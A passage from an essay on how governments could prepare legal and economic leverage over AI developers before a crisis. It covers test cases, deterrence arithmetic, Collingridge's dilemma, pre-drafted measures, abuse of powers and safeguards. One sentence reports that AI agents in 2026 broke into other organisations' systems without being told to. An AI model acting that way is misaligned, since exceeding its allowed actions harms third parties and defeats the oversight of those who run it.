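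Fearon also argues that bargaining can fail even when two sides know everything about each other, because one can't credibly promise to keep a deal. A developer that accepts one clause may fear another demand next year, and today's officials cannot bind their successors. Neither more research nor a confrontation would remove that fear.

### Powers that only a court can settle

The sceptic's argument is stronger on the law, at least in the United States. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and in 1793 the Supreme Court justices declined to answer a list of legal questions from George Washington's government. A judge will rule on whether a power is lawful only after someone has used it and someone else has objected. Even a real dispute may not settle the question, as the conflicting rulings on Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designations show.

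A legislature can often settle a legal question without waiting for a court. Nobody knows whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export under current law, but Congress could pass a law saying that it does, as the House of Representatives has twice voted to do. Legislators can also speed up a court case. When Congress passed a campaign-finance law in March 2002, it included a fast route to the Supreme Court, which ruled on the law in December 2003. Twenty months is a reasonable wait if the case starts before a crisis, though far too long during one.

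A test case is a real dispute that one side starts early, over something small, to get a ruling. American companies can sometimes bring one before they are penalized. In 1967, in *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner*, the Supreme Court let drug makers challenge a labelling rule before the government had enforced it, because they otherwise had to choose between the expense of obeying the rule and the risk of disobeying it. An agency could therefore publish a rule on withdrawing dangerous models before a crisis and let developers sue. This would work less well for export controls, because Congress has exempted them from most of the law that companies use to challenge agencies.

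Some countries do not need a live case to test a legal power. Canada's federal government can put legal questions directly to the Supreme Court. In 2011 the court advised that the government's draft national securities law went beyond Parliament's powers. The government could ask in the same way whether a planned shutdown power was constitutional.

But officials have a reason to avoid these routes. If they lose a test case, they also lose a threat that may have worked because nobody knew whether it would hold up in court. Still, it is better to lose in a quiet year, when there is time to ask the legislature for a better power, than during a crisis, when the government may be left with nothing. The Pentagon would also have learned little from a test case about how a judge would read Hegseth's posts, since he had not written them yet.

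### Levers that weaken once the target knows

A developer that knows what a government might do can prepare for it. China responded to export controls by developing its own chips, and a developer worried about losing cloud access could keep copies of its models with several cloud providers. On this argument, a government that looks for levers and talks about them will lose them.

But some levers work only if the target knows about them. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $300 million by releasing a model a month early, without finishing its safety tests, and a regulator could respond with a sales ban that cost the developer $6 billion. The early release stops being worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance of a ban is above

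$300 million ÷ $6 billion = 5%.

A developer that has never heard of the regulator's power will assume there is no chance of a ban and release the model. The regulator could still impose the ban afterwards, but it would be too late to prevent the release.

Washington already seems to benefit from this kind of deterrence. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how the administration stopped Anthropic from expanding access to its Mythos model and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. Both companies complied, partly because they feared what the government might do if they refused and partly because their own models worried them. Leicht expects that after the export letter of June 2026 no sane developer will release a frontier model without asking. If so, a letter that was in force for 18 days has changed how companies behave long after its withdrawal, although it is hard to separate fear of another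 letter from the companies' own caution.

A developer's preparation can also help the government. If a developer expects an order to withdraw a model within 24 hours, it may build software that can do so, which makes the order easier to give. But a developer that expects to lose its chip supply may stockpile chips, which weakens the threat. Officials should therefore consider how a developer would use information about their leverage before they publish it. They might announce the withdrawal power and its deadline but not disclose which small supplier a developer cannot replace.

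Keeping a lever secret preserves it for only one use, because every other developer will study the confrontation in which a government first uses it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can control it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on it that control is expensive and slow. In Collingridge's example, an early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Officials could do something about dust, but they could not have known enough to plan for cars' later effects on cities.

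The sceptic takes the dilemma to mean that regulators will always look for leverage too early or too late. At first they would not know what to ask a developer for, and by the time they knew, hospitals and government agencies would rely on the model too heavily for anyone to withdraw it. The second problem has already partly appeared. The Pentagon could have refused Anthropic's restrictions with little difficulty in 2024, before agencies had built Claude into their work.

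The first half of the argument is less convincing. A government can't predict every harm an AI model might do, but it can predict most of the demands it would make. Whether a model has helped someone make a virus or started attacking banks, officials will want the developer to disclose what it knows, pause a release or withdraw the model. They don't need to know which disaster is coming to find out whether they could enforce these demands. The royal commission would have had an easier task if it had needed only a way to take dangerous cars off the road.

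Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. A ministry could, for example, keep a second supplier for any model it relies on, which costs money every year but makes the first much easier to give up. Chatham House wants developers to build shutdown switches into their systems, along with "circuit breakers" that stop a model when its answers become dangerous. Both are easier to add while engineers are designing a system than after thousands of businesses have connected to it.

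The dilemma is hardest to escape with open-weight models. Nobody can recall one after its release, so the government has to decide beforehand, with whatever evidence it has.

### Findings that nobody uses

Even someone who rejects the sceptic's argument might doubt that looking for leverage before a crisis is worthwhile. Two years before the run on Northern Rock, British officials concluded that their powers over failing banks would be inadequate in a crisis, and they had still not strengthened them when the run began. Regulators could easily fail to act in time on a report about their leverage over AI developers, too.

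Chatham House offers a reason to draft measures before a crisis. Its researchers compared earlier crises, including the financial crisis, COVID-19 and the WannaCry cyberattack, and concluded that crises rarely produce new ways of governing. More often, they lead governments to use mechanisms that already exist. One example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which commits countries to phasing down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States and others had a full draft ready years before enough governments would support it, so negotiators could work from that text once support came.

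American legislation offers similar cases. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm writes that the bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A commission on cybersecurity published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack in December 2020. Congress drew on them for a 2022 law that requires companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The government carried out roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations within five years.

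That figure is better evidence than most stories about ignored warnings, because it starts with a list of proposals and counts what happened to them. It may still overstate how much preparation helps. The commission's members included serving legislators who, unlike analysts in a regulator's office, could sponsor its ideas in Congress. Chatham House also began with crises that had already happened, so its comparison can't show how many drafts remain unused.

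The form of a finding probably matters a great deal. The British officials had a conclusion about failing banks but no draft law. A minister in a crisis can do much more with a draft order and a legal opinion than with a paragraph saying that current powers are inadequate. Chatham House recommends settling the scope of a prepared agreement in advance but building it in separate parts, so governments can use only those that fit the crisis.

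### A catalogue of levers in the wrong hands

A government might also use the findings too eagerly. A list of ways to make an AI company obey would help a minister stop a dangerous model, but it would be just as useful for punishing a critic or taking control of the industry. Governments' habit of using prepared mechanisms can be harmful. Surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

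Leicht thinks governments are already moving towards this kind of control. Leicht invites readers to spend an afternoon with a language model, the US export rules and the Defense Production Act to work out how quickly a president could turn a private AI company into something close to a government body. The danger Leicht describes would grow gradually. The National Security Agency would decide which models count as sensitive, much of the information would become classified, and officials given a few weeks to examine a model could delay its release by testing slowly. Outside researchers would lose their chance to point out mistakes.

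Leicht also doubts that the public could easily reverse such control. A government that controlled the best models could use them to monitor chips and watch for rival developers, which would help it stay in control. Earlier technologies, such as the printing press, were less useful to governments for finding others who had them.

Leicht does, however, take the case for strong powers seriously, and the incidents of 2026 are good reason to. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without being told to, and people with worse intentions will eventually have equally capable models. When officials ask whether someone could steal a model or get round its safeguards, the most developers can honestly say is that it would take time or would not happen often. Few security officials would accept that answer. A government that could not stop a model during an attack on power stations would be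 failing at one of its most basic jobs.

Refusing to make a list would do little to prevent abuse. If an official can do the legal research in an afternoon, keeping it out of a public report protects nobody. Hegseth also announced his ban on all business with Anthropic without any legal basis, so legal research did not lead to it. A published list of powers, with their limits, would help the company's lawyers and the courts at least as much as the minister. But a map of a developer's weakest suppliers would mainly help people who want to apply pressure, so there is a good case for restricting who can see it.

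A list might even prevent some abuse by showing officials a narrower option. Leicht believes the administration overreacted with the export letter because it felt left out of Anthropic's decisions, and an official who knew of a narrower option might have taken it. A list would not have stopped Hegseth, who already had the narrower option of not buying Claude.

Leicht's safeguards would divide power among several bodies:

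- Congress would pass a basic law soon, before a crisis leads it to hand the executive broader powers.
- Civilian agencies would keep a role alongside the intelligence services.
- Whistleblowers, including those working on defence projects, would have legal protection.
- Outside evaluators would do much of the testing, which would weaken the argument that only intelligence agencies have the expertise.

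The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore help limit the government as well as the companies, provided they remain independent of both.

Chatham House proposes emergency powers that start automatically when specified conditions occur and are subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. Preset conditions make it harder for a minister to single out a company for its opinions, but they must be well chosen. A threshold based on deaths, for instance, would not have triggered the powers during the Hugging Face breach, and a vague one would leave the minister with as much discretion as before.

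Expiry dates are a common safeguard with a mixed record. Congress set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The last temporary provisions did not lapse until March 2020. An expiry date on a whole law guarantees a debate, but legislators who fear being blamed for the next attack will usually vote to renew. An expiry date on each order is a stronger protection. If an order to withdraw a model lapsed after 30 days unless a judge renewed it, officials would have to produce their evidence during the dispute.

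Judicial review also has to be fast. In San Francisco, Anthropic waited 27 days for a suspension order and about six months for a final ruling, long enough for a smaller company to go out of business. The export letter was in force for 18 days and ended without a ruling. Had the law required a judge to review the letter within a week, Anthropic would have had some protection, and the next developer would know more about what the government can do.
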